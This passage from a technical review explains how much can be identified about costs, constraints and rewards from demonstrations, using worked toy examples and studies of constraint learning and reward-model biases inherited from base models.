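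They tried this on a toy problem with five quadratic costs and 100 noisy copies of one observation. The average lower bound was 3.78, and the upper bound and the true distance were both 4.09. A faster method, which minimizes violations of the optimality conditions instead of distance, chose weights whose optimal behavior was 6.98 from the observations. Relying on that method would have overstated the cost family's misfit by about 70%.

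If the lower bound is larger than the error the analyst can tolerate, no weights fit well enough and the family needs to be changed. If the upper bound is smaller than that tolerance, some weights fit well enough. In the toy problem, a tolerance of 3.9 would fall between the bounds, which would not settle whether any weights fit well enough. The tolerance should reflect the accuracy of the measurements. Bečanović and colleagues note that hip angles measured during walking can be wrong by several degrees, so a misfit of that size is no reason to reject a cost.

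A large distance means something in the model is wrong, but it could be the features, the assumption that the person optimizes, or the assumed limits on movement. A small distance shows only that the family can reproduce the behavior. Suppose the robot's designer adds a third feature, the squared distance to a point at (10, 50). Weights of 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40 then explain the person's correction perfectly, but they would do so even if that point meant nothing to the person, because three such features can explain any position inside a triangle. The designer would learn more from several corrections that one set of weights must explain.

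The method's published bounds cover only convex quadratic costs and problems of moderate size, and the examples contain no human data.

### Evidence from human movement

Movement researchers have often assumed that people minimize their squared error. *Interference and Shaping in Sensorimotor Adaptations with Rewards* describes this assumption as analytically or computationally convenient. It says such models can be a good approximation, but earlier research found that they tend to penalize large errors too heavily.

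Where people aim can reveal the shape of this penalty only if their errors are lopsided. If a thrower's darts scatter evenly around the aiming point, the best aim is usually the center of the target, whether the penalty is linear, squared or cubed. Suppose instead that 80% of throws land 1 cm to the left of the aiming point and 20% land 4 cm to the right.

| Penalty for a miss | Best aiming point | Penalty for 4 cm compared with 1 cm |
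|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the miss | 1.00 cm right of center | 4 times |
| Miss to the power 1.5 | 0.71 cm right | 8 times |
| Squared miss | Center | 16 times |
| Cubed miss | 0.67 cm left | 64 times |

A thrower who aims 0.71 cm to the right is therefore not minimizing the squared penalty. Aiming 1 cm to the right would be harder to interpret, because it is also best for someone who cares only about hitting a small target. *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning* also distinguishes penalties that depend on the size of an error from those that depend on the chance of success.

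Another test is how people correct their errors. If error and effort both carry squared penalties, the best correction is a fixed fraction of the error, so a 12° error should lead to twice the correction of a 6° error. Kim, Morehead and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant errors reveal limitations in motor correction*, found that people's automatic corrections grew with the error only below 6°. An analyst who still assumes that people make the best correction could conclude that the penalty for error stops getting steeper at 6°. The researchers instead suggest that the motor system can correct only a limited amount at once, in which case the plateau is weak evidence of how much people mind large errors.

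Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011) report in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* that most of the many costs proposed for arm movements agreed with experimental data, so it was unclear which ones the brain uses. *A Hybrid Framework for Understanding and Predicting Human Reaching Motions* makes a similar point about three well-known models, which respectively minimize jerk (the rate of change of acceleration), changes in joint torque, and the variability of the movement. Each model fits experimental data well, but researchers have tested them only in specific settings, and their predictions sometimes differ.

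Different costs can lead to very similar movements. According to *The Inactivation Principle*, people reach along nearly straight paths with a bell-shaped speed profile across a wide range of distances, speeds and loads. For a straight 30 cm reach that starts and ends at rest, minimizing squared jerk and minimizing squared acceleration both give a smooth movement with a single, symmetric peak in speed, and the predicted hand positions never differ by more than 1.6 cm. But halving the time allowed multiplies the squared-jerk cost by 32 and the squared-acceleration cost by 8. The two costs would therefore give very different estimates of how much people dislike hurrying, even though they predict almost identical movements.

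Experiments can still rule out some explanations. *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement* compared recorded reaches with the predictions of three simple costs and a weighted combination:

| Assumed cost | Average error in the predicted hand path |
|---|---|
| Combination | 5.5 cm |
| Kinematic (based on the motion alone) | 6.2 cm |
| Dynamic (based on forces) | 11.4 cm |
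| Energetic | 15.5 cm |

Both the combination and the kinematic cost predicted the reaches significantly better than the other two, so people were not simply saving energy. The difference between these two was not significant, and the combination had an advantage because the researchers chose its weights to fit the movements. The prediction errors therefore don't show whether saving energy was a secondary motive or played no part.

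### The case for restrictive forms

Without restrictions on the cost, analysts run into the degenerate explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann described. For example, the driver who follows the rule u = −x − 2v also minimizes (u + x + 2v)². Pauwels and colleagues call such solutions mathematical artifacts and recommend using prior knowledge to rule them out, such as by requiring convexity or limiting the variables that the cost can depend on.

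Restrictive forms also need less data. With a fixed set of basis functions, four times as many trajectories roughly halve the sampling error in Nakano's method. If the analyst keeps adding functions to shrink the error from the basis as well, halving the total error takes about 25 times as many trajectories, according to the guarantee for one common type of basis. An analyst with a few hundred trajectories may get a more accurate answer from a slightly wrong form than from a flexible one.

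A cost with a few weights is easier to read and question than a neural network with thousands of parameters. If a robot's cost has weights only for the person and the shelf, an engineer can notice that the laptop is missing before anyone has to move a cup.

The wrong form may do no harm if it is used only to predict within the observed range. At any price from 0 to 2, the workshop owner's output is almost the same whether the cost is x² or x² + 0.001x¹⁰, so a buyer who will never order more than 1 unit can use either. Restrictive forms are also easier to contradict. A single trip at varying speed rules out every cost of the form 1 + (α/2)u², but a family that includes a cost like (u + x + 2v)² for every possible rule can explain any driver.

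## Separating evidence from assumption in learned constraints

A constraint forbids an action, whereas a cost only makes it less attractive. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) infers constraints from the options that people pass up. If an analyst knows what cost a person is trying to minimize, and the person takes one route when a lower-cost route seems available, something on the lower-cost route must be forbidden.

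Suppose a warehouse floor is a grid of three rows and five columns, and a worker pushes a cart one cell at a time, never diagonally, from the left end of the middle row to the right end. The straight route takes four moves and crosses the three cells in between, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The worker instead goes down to the bottom row, along it and back up, which takes six moves. Only the straight route is shorter, so if the worker wants to make as few moves as possible, at least one of cells 1, 2 and 3 must be forbidden.

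### Three cells and seven patterns

Suppose the analyst already knows that all the other cells are allowed. That leaves eight patterns of forbidden cells, and the trip rules out only the one in which cells 1, 2 and 3 are all allowed. Further assumptions shorten the list:

| Assumption | Sets of forbidden cells that fit | Number | Patterns that forbid cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | {1}, {2}, {3}, {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 3}, {1, 2, 3} | 7 | 4 |
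| One connected obstacle | {1}, {2}, {3}, {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 2, 3} | 6 | 4 |
| As few cells as possible | {1}, {2}, {3} | 3 | 1 |

The trip itself shows that the seven cells the worker used are safe. The top row counts as safe only because the analyst said so in advance. Cells 1, 2 and 3 are undetermined under all three assumptions because, for each cell, one pattern that fits the evidence allows it and another forbids it. No cell is known to be unsafe.

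Whether this matters depends on what we need to know. Every pattern blocks the straight route, which is enough information for a robot that needs to cross the middle row but not for one that needs to pick up a box from cell 2.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that methods in this field generally assume a known reward and look for the smallest constraint that explains the data, to make the answer unique. In the warehouse, the smallest constraint still isn't unique. Choosing the smallest constraint also favors permissive answers, since a program that decides cell 1 is forbidden will treat cells 2 and 3 as open. More data would be safer, because if the worker later fetches boxes from cells 1 and 3, cell 2 must be the forbidden one, whatever we assume about the size or shape of obstacles.

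The inference also requires the worker to plan reasonably efficiently. Chou and colleagues allow for demonstrators whose costs are up to a fraction δ above the lowest possible. They treat a route as unsafe only if it costs less than the demonstrated cost divided by 1 + δ. With δ = 0.25, the threshold is 6/1.25 = 4.8 moves, and the straight route, at 4 moves, is still below it. With δ = 0.5, the threshold is exactly 4, so the inference that something is forbidden fails once the worker's routes can be 50% longer than necessary.

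An error in the assumed reward can do more damage. Suppose nothing is forbidden, but cell 2 is noisy and the worker would make three extra moves to avoid it. The straight route is then as unattractive as a seven-move route, so the worker takes the same detour. We could tell the two explanations apart if new shelving lengthened the detour to ten moves, because a worker who only dislikes the noise would then go straight. Chou and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the analyst knows the cost function. If that function is wrong, the analyst can infer a constraint that doesn't exist.

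### Labeling only what every fitting constraint agrees on

Real obstacles are rarely divided into cells. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) describes the forbidden region with a family of shapes, such as a single box or a union of several boxes. The method samples many routes with lower cost than the demonstrated one, then searches for shapes that contain none of the states the demonstrators visited and at least one state from each sampled route.

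Many shapes may fit, so the program labels a state only if all of them agree on it. To check a state, it searches once for a fitting shape that allows the state and once for a fitting shape that forbids it. If no fitting shape allows the state, it is guaranteed unsafe. If none forbids it, it is guaranteed safe. If both searches succeed, the state is undetermined. This applies the idea of an identified set to one state at a time.

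Chou and colleagues prove how far users can trust these labels:

| Family of shapes | Guaranteed-safe and guaranteed-unsafe labels |
|---|---|
| Correct | Always right |
| Too rich, such as more boxes than necessary | Always right, but possibly fewer of them |
| Too poor, such as too few boxes | Either kind can be wrong |

If the family is correct, the true constraint is one of the candidate shapes, so any label shared by all of them must be right. A richer family still contains the true constraint, and its additional shapes can only make shared labels rarer. If the family is too limited to include the true constraint, all the candidate shapes can give the same wrong label. The theorem also assumes that the demonstrations are optimal and that time passes in discrete steps. In continuous time, the program checks each route only at intervals, so the guaranteed-unsafe region can extend slightly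 beyond the true boundary.

The warehouse shows how both labels can be wrong. Suppose cells 1 and 3 are forbidden and cell 2 is an open gap, but the analyst assumes that the forbidden cells form a single box. The worker must get from the cell above cell 1 to the cell below it, and takes four moves around the end of the row instead of two straight down. Only cell 1 lies on the shorter route, so it must be forbidden. A similar trip shows that cell 3 is forbidden. Any single box that covers both cells also covers cell 2, so the program wrongly labels cell 2 guaranteed unsafe.

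The opposite error, labeling a forbidden cell safe, is more dangerous. Suppose the worker goes around cell 1, walks straight through cell 2, and never has a reason to cross cell 3, which is actually forbidden. A single box that covers cell 1 but not cell 2 can't also cover cell 3, so the program labels cell 3 guaranteed safe even though nobody has entered it. If the analyst allowed two boxes, cell 3 would be undetermined.

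When the number of boxes is unknown, Chou and colleagues add them one at a time and stop as soon as the data fit. This preserves a weaker guarantee that every box in the answer overlaps the real forbidden region somewhere. If a box didn't, the program could have removed it and fitted the data with fewer. But stopping early can also leave too few boxes to represent the real forbidden region, as in the last example, where a single box fits all the data. Data alone can't set an upper limit on the number of boxes, because an obstacle that no demonstrator had to avoid doesn't affect the demonstrations. An analyst who knows from a floor plan that there are at most ten obstacles can allow ten boxes and recover the full guarantees, but more states will be left undetermined.

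The same trade-off appeared in their simulation of a U-shaped obstacle, which takes three boxes to represent. After two demonstrations, two boxes were enough to fit the data, and the program labeled some safe states as unsafe. After a third demonstration, it needed a third box to fit the data. It then made no false labels, but it also labeled a smaller share of the region.

The assumed shape also supplies labels that could not be learned from any number of demonstrations. Suppose the forbidden region is a solid block of five by five cells. Any route into the block must first enter one of the 16 outer cells, so a hollow ring of those cells explains every detour equally well. Chou and colleagues prove that, unless the assumed shape fills in the interior, demonstrations can reveal at most an outer layer one step thick. The difference between the ring and the block is harmless for a cart that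 moves like the worker's, but it could matter for a drone that might land in the middle.

If a constraint is assumed to have a suitable shape, it can be learned from very little data. In one simulation, seven optimal demonstrations were enough to learn box-shaped limits on the position and orientation of a robot arm's hand, and every guaranteed label was correct. A neural network trained on the same demonstrations was less accurate, and its accuracy depended on the random starting weights. The network did about as well as the boxes when the obstacle was diagonal, a shape that no finite number of upright boxes can match exactly.

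In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) point out that the guaranteed-safe region can be tiny or split into disconnected pieces, so a robot may have no route that is guaranteed safe even when the labels are correct. They instead start from a prior over constraints, remove those that don't fit the demonstrations, and let the robot plan a route with an acceptable probability of being safe. The robot updates these probabilities as it observes more of its surroundings.

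Until then, the relative odds of the remaining constraints depend only on the prior. If the analyst treats every allowed pattern that fits the warehouse data as equally likely, the probability that cell 2 is forbidden is 57% when all seven fitting patterns are allowed, 67% when the forbidden cells must form one connected obstacle, and 33% when there must be as few forbidden cells as possible.

### A safe set that follows from the structure of the problem

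*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids choosing a shape for the constraint. It studies limits on expected totals, such as the average time per trip that a driver spends close behind another car. The demonstrators have different, unknown goals but obey the same unknown limits.

Suppose three drivers all obey these limits, and each limit applies to a weighted sum of two features: minutes of fast driving and minutes of close following per trip. Ana averages 10 minutes of fast driving and no close following. Ben averages 10 minutes of close following and no fast driving. Cleo does neither. Someone who tosses a coin before each trip to decide whether to drive like Ana or Ben will average 5 minutes of each. The weighted sum for this mixture is halfway between Ana's and Ben's, so if both of them are within a limit, the mixture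 is too. The same is true of any weighted average of the three drivers. Every policy whose averages fall inside the triangle with corners (10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, 0) is therefore safe.

A policy that averages 10 minutes on each feature falls outside the triangle. The real rule might be a limit of 10 minutes on the total, which forbids this policy, or separate limits of 10 minutes on each feature, which allow it. All three drivers obey both rules, so we can't tell from their driving which one is real. Lindner and colleagues prove that for every policy outside the region, some combination of goals and limits explains all the demonstrations and forbids that policy, so no larger region can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions.

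The region is convex, meaning it contains every point between any two of its members. Assuming convexity is much better justified than assuming a single box in the warehouse, because convexity follows from defining constraints as limits on expected totals. It also does not restrict the physical shape of obstacles.

However, the argument depends on the features. Suppose the danger is driving fast and close at the same time. A driver who does both at once for 5 minutes has the same averages as the coin-tosser, but may break a limit that Ana and Ben obey. The guarantee fails unless the analyst adds "fast and close" as a third feature. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the analyst can avoid this by using the frequency of every action in every state as the features. For realistic driving, the analyst has to choose the features, and a poor choice can make the region unsafe.

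Every demonstration must also be safe, because one reckless driver would stretch the triangle. The demonstrators don't have to be optimal, and the analyst doesn't have to know their goals or the transition probabilities. Lindner and colleagues assume optimal or softmax behavior only to prove that, with enough demonstrations, the best policy in the region becomes as good as the best policy under the true limits. If the analyst estimates the averages from a limited number of trips, the guarantee becomes approximate.

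In tests on simulated 10-by-10 grids with 20 goals and 10 cells with limits on how often the agent could visit them, the method's policies were always safe, and their reward approached the best safe reward as the number of demonstrations grew. Three versions of inverse reinforcement learning, which represented the limits as penalties in the reward, all produced unsafe policies, including one that was given the demonstrators' true rewards.

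In a driving simulator, the method learned from demonstrations of left and right turns at an intersection and then had to produce policies for going straight. These policies were again safe, and they achieved high rewards with about 200 demonstrations. Some of this safety came from the car stopping before the intersection, for a reward of zero, when the optimizer couldn't find a policy inside the safe region. The demonstrations came from optimized controllers rather than people, so the experiment doesn't test the assumption that human demonstrators are safe.

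### When a limit looks like a preference

A small example shows why the penalties failed. Suppose a taxi driver chooses each day between the airport and the station, and a permit allows the airport on at most 75% of days on average. The airport gives 2 more units of reward than the station, so a driver who maximizes reward goes there on exactly 75% of days. A penalty on airport days can reproduce this only if it is exactly 2, which makes the driver indifferent between the two places. But then going to the airport every day, which breaks the limit, is equally good.

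The airport is worth 5 more to a second driver, who also goes there on 75% of days, but reproducing that choice requires a penalty of 5. No single penalty fits both drivers, although the same permit explains both drivers' choices. Lindner and colleagues prove that constrained problems can have each of these difficulties.

Limits on behavior can also make preferences harder to infer. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that more rewards fit the same behavior when a constraint is active, meaning that the behavior is right at the limit. Suppose the first driver is a softmax chooser with a noise scale of 1 and would go to the airport on 88% of days without the permit, but the permit limits this to 75%. An analyst who doesn't know about the permit would infer a reward gap of ln 3, or about 1.10, instead of the true value of 2. If the analyst knew about the permit, they could infer only that the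 gap is at least 1.10, because even a gap of 20 would produce the same behavior.

In general, each active constraint adds to the ambiguity from potential shaping, because the reward for whatever it limits could be higher by any amount. An inactive constraint adds no ambiguity. If the permit allowed the airport on up to 90% of days, the driver would choose it on 88%, and the analyst could work out that the reward gap is 2.

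If the city abolished permits, the analyst who had never heard of them would predict that the share would stay at 75%. The other analyst could predict only that it would be between 75% and 100%. Changing the reward can show whether a limit is active. A bonus worth 1 for each day at the airport would raise the share to 89% if there were no limit, but leave it at 75% if the permit were restricting the driver.

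Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measured the effect of ignoring constraints on a grid with 36 cells and two areas that the agent could enter only rarely. They learned rewards from the demonstrator's exact behavior, so there was no sampling error. They used two forms of reward, one with a weight for each of the 20 boundary cells and one with a weight for each of the 36 cells. The table shows how much value an agent lost by using the learned reward instead of the true one.

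| Weights in the reward | Method accounts for the limits? | Value lost with the limits in force | Value lost after removing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Yes | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 36 | Yes | 0.00 | 0.002 |
| 20 | No | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 36 | No | 0.01 | 0.59 |

Among the methods that ignored the limits, the more flexible reward did better while the limits were in place and worse after they were removed. It had enough weights to imitate most of the limits' effect, so an analyst who checked only the original setting would have preferred it even though it transferred worst.

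### Different methods on the same demonstrations

Liu and colleagues compared four ways of learning constraints from the same demonstrations. They trained agents to obey known constraints, so they could check the results. They chose limits that an unconstrained agent tended to break, such as a highway speed limit of 40 meters per second.

The four methods differ in how they represent constraints and discourage unnecessary ones. The penalty method lowers the reward for behavior that looks unlike the demonstrations. The classifier method trains a network to distinguish demonstrated behavior from the agent's own. The maximum-entropy method assumes that demonstrators choose among the allowed trajectories by softmax, and it discourages large constraints. The Bayesian method, which Liu and colleagues introduced, learns a distribution over constraints and uses a prior to limit their size and spread.

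The table shows how often the resulting policies broke the true constraint:

| Task | Penalty | Classifier | Maximum entropy | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged running robot | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Four-legged robot | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Balancing a pole | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Two-legged walking robot | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimming robot | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
| Highway speed | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
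| Highway distance | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

No method was best at everything. The penalty method had the lowest violation rate, or tied for it, on six of the seven tasks, but it always broke the constraint when balancing a pole. On the highway tasks, its low violation rates came with average rewards of −19 and −17, while the other methods scored between −1 and 5. Liu and colleagues trained each method only five times per robot task and three times per highway task, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The penalty method also optimizes its policy differently from the other three, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of how each method represents a constraint.

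A low violation rate doesn't show that a method has found the right constraint. Liu and colleagues compared maps of the learned and true constraints on seven-by-seven grids. Every method except the penalty method produced policies that mostly matched the demonstrator's, but the learned maps were very different from the true ones and usually forbade too many cells. Discouraging large constraints had only a limited effect.

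The warehouse suggests one reason why a method can forbid too much. Suppose the analyst assumes that the worker picks at random among the shortest allowed routes, as a maximum-entropy demonstrator with very little noise would. Forbidding more cells leaves fewer six-move routes, which makes the route that the worker took more likely:

| Forbidden cells | Six-move routes still allowed | Probability of the worker's route |
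|---|---|---|
| {2} | 8 | 12.5% |
| {1} or {3} | 6 | 16.7% |
| {1, 2} or {2, 3} | 4 | 25% |
| {1, 3} or {1, 2, 3} | 2 | 50% |

If the worker takes the bottom row on five trips in a row, the data are 243 times as likely when cells 1 and 3 are both forbidden as when only cell 1 is. A method that maximizes the probability of the data will forbid at least cells 1 and 3, unless it penalizes larger constraints strongly enough to outweigh the data. But the worker may take the bottom row out of habit when only cell 2 is forbidden. More such trips would then add to the apparent evidence for the wrong answer.

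Even if the worker does choose at random, these trips can't show whether cell 2 is also forbidden. We would infer that the forbidden cells are {1, 3} if we preferred small constraints, or {1, 2, 3} if we assumed a single connected obstacle.

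## Measuring what the base model contributes to a reward model

The assumptions in a neural reward model are harder to write down than the assumption that a forbidden region is a single box. The model may have billions of weights and only 100,000 comparisons to set them, so many settings fit the comparisons equally well. Training starts from the base model's weights and usually ends not far from them, so the starting weights act as an assumption about every answer that the comparisons don't cover.

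Suppose a reward model scores each answer by multiplying one feature of it by 2. The feature comes from the base model, and the 2 is learned from comparisons between answers. None of those comparisons includes the one-word answers "freedom" or "love".

| Answer | Feature, base model 1 | Score | Feature, base model 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| "Love" | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

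Both reward models can fit every comparison equally well and still rank the two words in opposite orders.

Crossed experiments, which vary the base model and the comparisons separately, can measure such differences.

### Reward models that differ only in their random seeds

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, changing only the random seed. The seed determines the initial weights and the sample of text. They then trained five reward models from each copy, also with different seeds, which gave 25 for each task and model size.

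On new comparisons of the same kind as the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For the largest size, with 3 billion weights, accuracy averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. The models differed much more when they had to pick the best of several new summaries written by a language model:

| Summaries to choose from | Same pick, same pretrained copy | Same pick, different pretrained copies | Same pick by chance |
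|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 4 | 74% | 62% | 25% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

With 16 summaries, two reward models from different pretrained copies disagreed 60% of the time, and two from the same copy disagreed 43% of the time. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from randomness in preference training, and differences in pretraining add another 17 percentage points. An audit that compared only two base models, with one training run each, could mistake variation from preference training for an effect of pretraining.

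How good the picks appear also depends on which reward model scores them. When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its picks an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for summaries chosen at random. Other reward models from the same pretrained copy gave those picks 2.63 on average, and models from different copies gave them 2.35. The apparent improvement over random choice therefore shrank by about a tenth when the scoring model came from the same copy and by about a quarter when it came from a different one.

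Preference data determine the scores for each question only up to an added constant, so Eisenstein and colleagues had to fix that constant to make scores from different models comparable. They added a small penalty that pushes the two scores in each comparison to sum to zero.

Developers normally choose between base models that differ in far more than a seed, and later studies have looked at those choices.

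### Word scores from ten public reward models

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten public reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or fragment of text that a language model handles as one unit. Four of the reward models start from Google's Gemma and six from Meta's Llama. One developer had made reward models from both families with the same preference data. Variations of "love" scored highest in the Gemma version, and variations of "freedom" scored highest in the Llama version.

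For each of the 45 pairs of reward models, the researchers measured how similarly the two models ranked the tokens. Whether a pair shared a base-model family accounted for 27% of the variance in similarity. As with other variance shares, this figure depends on which other variables the analysis includes. When the researchers added developer, model size and position on RewardBench, a leaderboard for reward models, leaderboard position accounted for most of the effect, and the remaining association with the base model was weak (p < 0.10).

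Comparing these ten models can't cleanly separate the explanations, because models with similar leaderboard positions often also share a base-model family and are similar in size. Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion weights and ranked second, third and fifth on the leaderboard. All six Llama models have 3 to 8 billion weights and ranked between tenth and twentieth.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied the same ten reward models again in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They used a psychologists' dictionary of words about agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "ability"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "family"). The reward models scored 263 of these words as answers to 54 versions of a question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

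When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which psychologists call a medium effect. The two families' rankings overlap a good deal. If they followed bell curves of equal width, a random ranking from the family that ranks a type of word higher would be above one from the other family about 61% of the time.

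The difference was clearer among the ten highest-scoring tokens, which matter most when a language model learns to maximize the reward. Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words in their top ten, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

Both differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. This is evidence that they don't come from familiarity alone, because a model that gave high scores to familiar words regardless of the question would rank them highly both times. Familiarity is a reasonable concern because, in the 2025 study, more common words tended to score higher in most of the models, even as answers to "the worst thing ever".

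A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. As answers to "the best thing", Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question changed to the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect which words a model family scores highly in general more than they reflect its values.

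### Tracing the difference to the base models

If reward models inherit this difference, it should already exist in the language models they start from. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 of the nouns as answers to the same questions. Llama ranked agency words higher than Gemma did and communion words lower, and these differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The pattern appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions, so later training can't be its only source.

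They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. When a developer trains a language model to maximize a reward while keeping it close to its original behavior, the ideal model gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times an exponential function of its reward. So the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities is, apart from a scale and a constant, the reward that would turn one model into the other.

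The raw logarithm overweights answers that both models would almost never produce. Suppose a meaningless token has a probability of one in a billion in Gemma and one in a million in Llama, while "love" has a probability of 50% in Gemma and 20% in Llama. The logarithm of the Llama-to-Gemma ratio is 6.9 for the meaningless token but only −0.92 for "love". Christian and colleagues multiply each logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, which gives about 0.000003 for the meaningless token and −0.32 for "love".

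They tested this measure on a copy of Gemma they had trained to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". When the test used the same chat format as the training, those ten words were the measure's ten highest-scoring tokens.

For the reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest of more than 85,000 shared tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that the researchers tried. With Llama 3.2 3B held fixed, the gap between the two words grew from 0.89 for the Gemma model with 2 billion weights to 1.94 for the one with 27 billion. Some of that growth could come from larger models concentrating their probability on fewer answers, since the measure gives more weight to likely words.

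### Training different base models on the same comparisons

To test whether training on preference data removes the inherited difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-following versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, with identical settings. They used all of one dataset (about 77,000 comparisons) and samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another.

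The researchers checked the models trained on 77,000 comparisons every 1,000 steps during the 9,578-step training run. The gap between Gemma and Llama on agency and communion words was widest at the first check, narrowed over the next few checks, and stayed roughly constant from about a third of the way through training. It narrowed because the Llama version's scores for communion words such as "families" rose, as did the Gemma version's scores for agency words such as "choice".

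The gap may plateau because the comparisons cover only part of it. Suppose it starts at 10 units, with 6 from kinds of answer that the comparisons include and 4 from kinds that they don't. Training can remove the 6, but repeating the same comparisons provides no information about the 4, though more varied comparisons might.

The final gap between the Gemma and Llama versions depended on the number of comparisons but little on their source. Bringing the two versions close together took roughly 100,000 comparisons, more than many public preference datasets contain.

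Results from a third reward model, based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, suggest that 100,000 is not a general threshold. This model favored communion words even more than the Gemma version did. The gap between it and the other two remained after training on the largest dataset, and seemed to widen during training on the 77,000 comparisons.

The other result is that Gemma- and Llama-based reward models still had a large gap after a different group trained them on more than 630,000 comparisons. But that group used a training method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its preferences. Christian and colleagues note that separating the effect of this method from that of the base model would take more targeted experiments.

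They list other limits too. They tested agency and communion in the training runs, and other values might need more data. Their own reward models had only 2 or 3 billion weights, so they could not tell how the amount of data needed changes with model size. They also fixed the random seeds, so the runs are reproducible but don't show how much the gap would vary between seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues found that this variation can be large.

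Even a perfect version of this experiment would measure only the combined effect of all the differences between Gemma and Llama, including their pretraining text, architecture, tokenization, size and instruction training. The instruction training may itself have used human preferences, so some of the apparent base-model effect could come from earlier preference data. Knowing the combined effect is enough for a developer who only has to choose between the two models. Someone who wants to fix the bias needs to know which differences matter, and would have to vary them one at a time, as the T5 experiment did with the seed.

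### Separating the data, the base model and the loss

A bias that appears in many reward models could come from the preference data, from the base models, or from the training loss, the formula that training minimizes. Suppose a reward model gives the longer of two equally good answers a higher score 65% of the time. Its developer retrains it three times, changing one thing each time:

| Change | Longer answer scores higher |
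|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Different base model | 63% |
| Comparisons balanced for length | 54% |
| Penalty for length added to the loss | 51% |

Balancing the comparisons removes 11 of the 15 excess points, so the data are probably the main source. The penalty removes even more, but a strong enough penalty can cancel a bias from any source, so this doesn't show that the ordinary loss caused it. A better test of the loss would be to replace it with another that doesn't use length.

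The developer also needs a fair measure of the bias, but asking a language model to lengthen an answer may change its tone too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by rewriting each answer twice. Suppose a short answer scores 1.0, a lengthened rewrite scores 1.8, and a second rewrite that shortens the long version scores 1.5. Comparing the original with the long version suggests that length adds 0.8, but comparing the two rewrites, which both have the language model's tone, suggests that it adds only 0.3.

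*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models for persistent biases. The developer Skywork trained three of them, using the same procedure on different base models. The research institute AllenAI trained a fourth, using a different procedure on a Llama model of the same size. These four form part of a crossed experiment.

The researchers measured how often each reward model gave its highest score to a wrong answer the user had suggested, on questions the model otherwise got right. They also measured calibration, meaning how strongly an answer's correctness correlated with a higher score for stating it confidently.

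| Training procedure | Base model | Favors the user's wrong answer | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Llama, 8 billion weights | 31% | 0.35 |
| Skywork | Qwen, 8 billion | 24% | 0.18 |
| Skywork | Qwen, 0.6 billion | 43% | 0.07 |
| AllenAI | Llama, 8 billion | 58% | 0.27 |

Switching the base model from Llama to Qwen at the same size shifted agreement with the user by 7 points, while changing the training procedure shifted it by 27. The base model mattered more for calibration, with a difference of 0.17 compared with 0.08 for the training procedure. Whether the base model or the training matters more therefore depends on what is measured, even for the same set of reward models.

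Nobody applied the AllenAI procedure to Qwen, so we can't tell whether it would have had the same effect there. The two procedures may also differ in data and loss. Because each reward model was tested only on questions it could get right without a suggestion, the 31% and 58% come from somewhat different sets of questions.

Adding training data can reverse a feature's effect on a reward model's scores, even when the base model stays the same. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two OpenAssistant reward models built on the same small base model. OpenAssistant trained the first on three datasets about answer quality, and the second on those three plus 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. With the other measured features held constant, being harmless lowered an answer's score by 0.85 in the first model and raised it by 2.09 in the second. Eloquence raised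 the score by 1.40 in the first and by 0.81 in the second.

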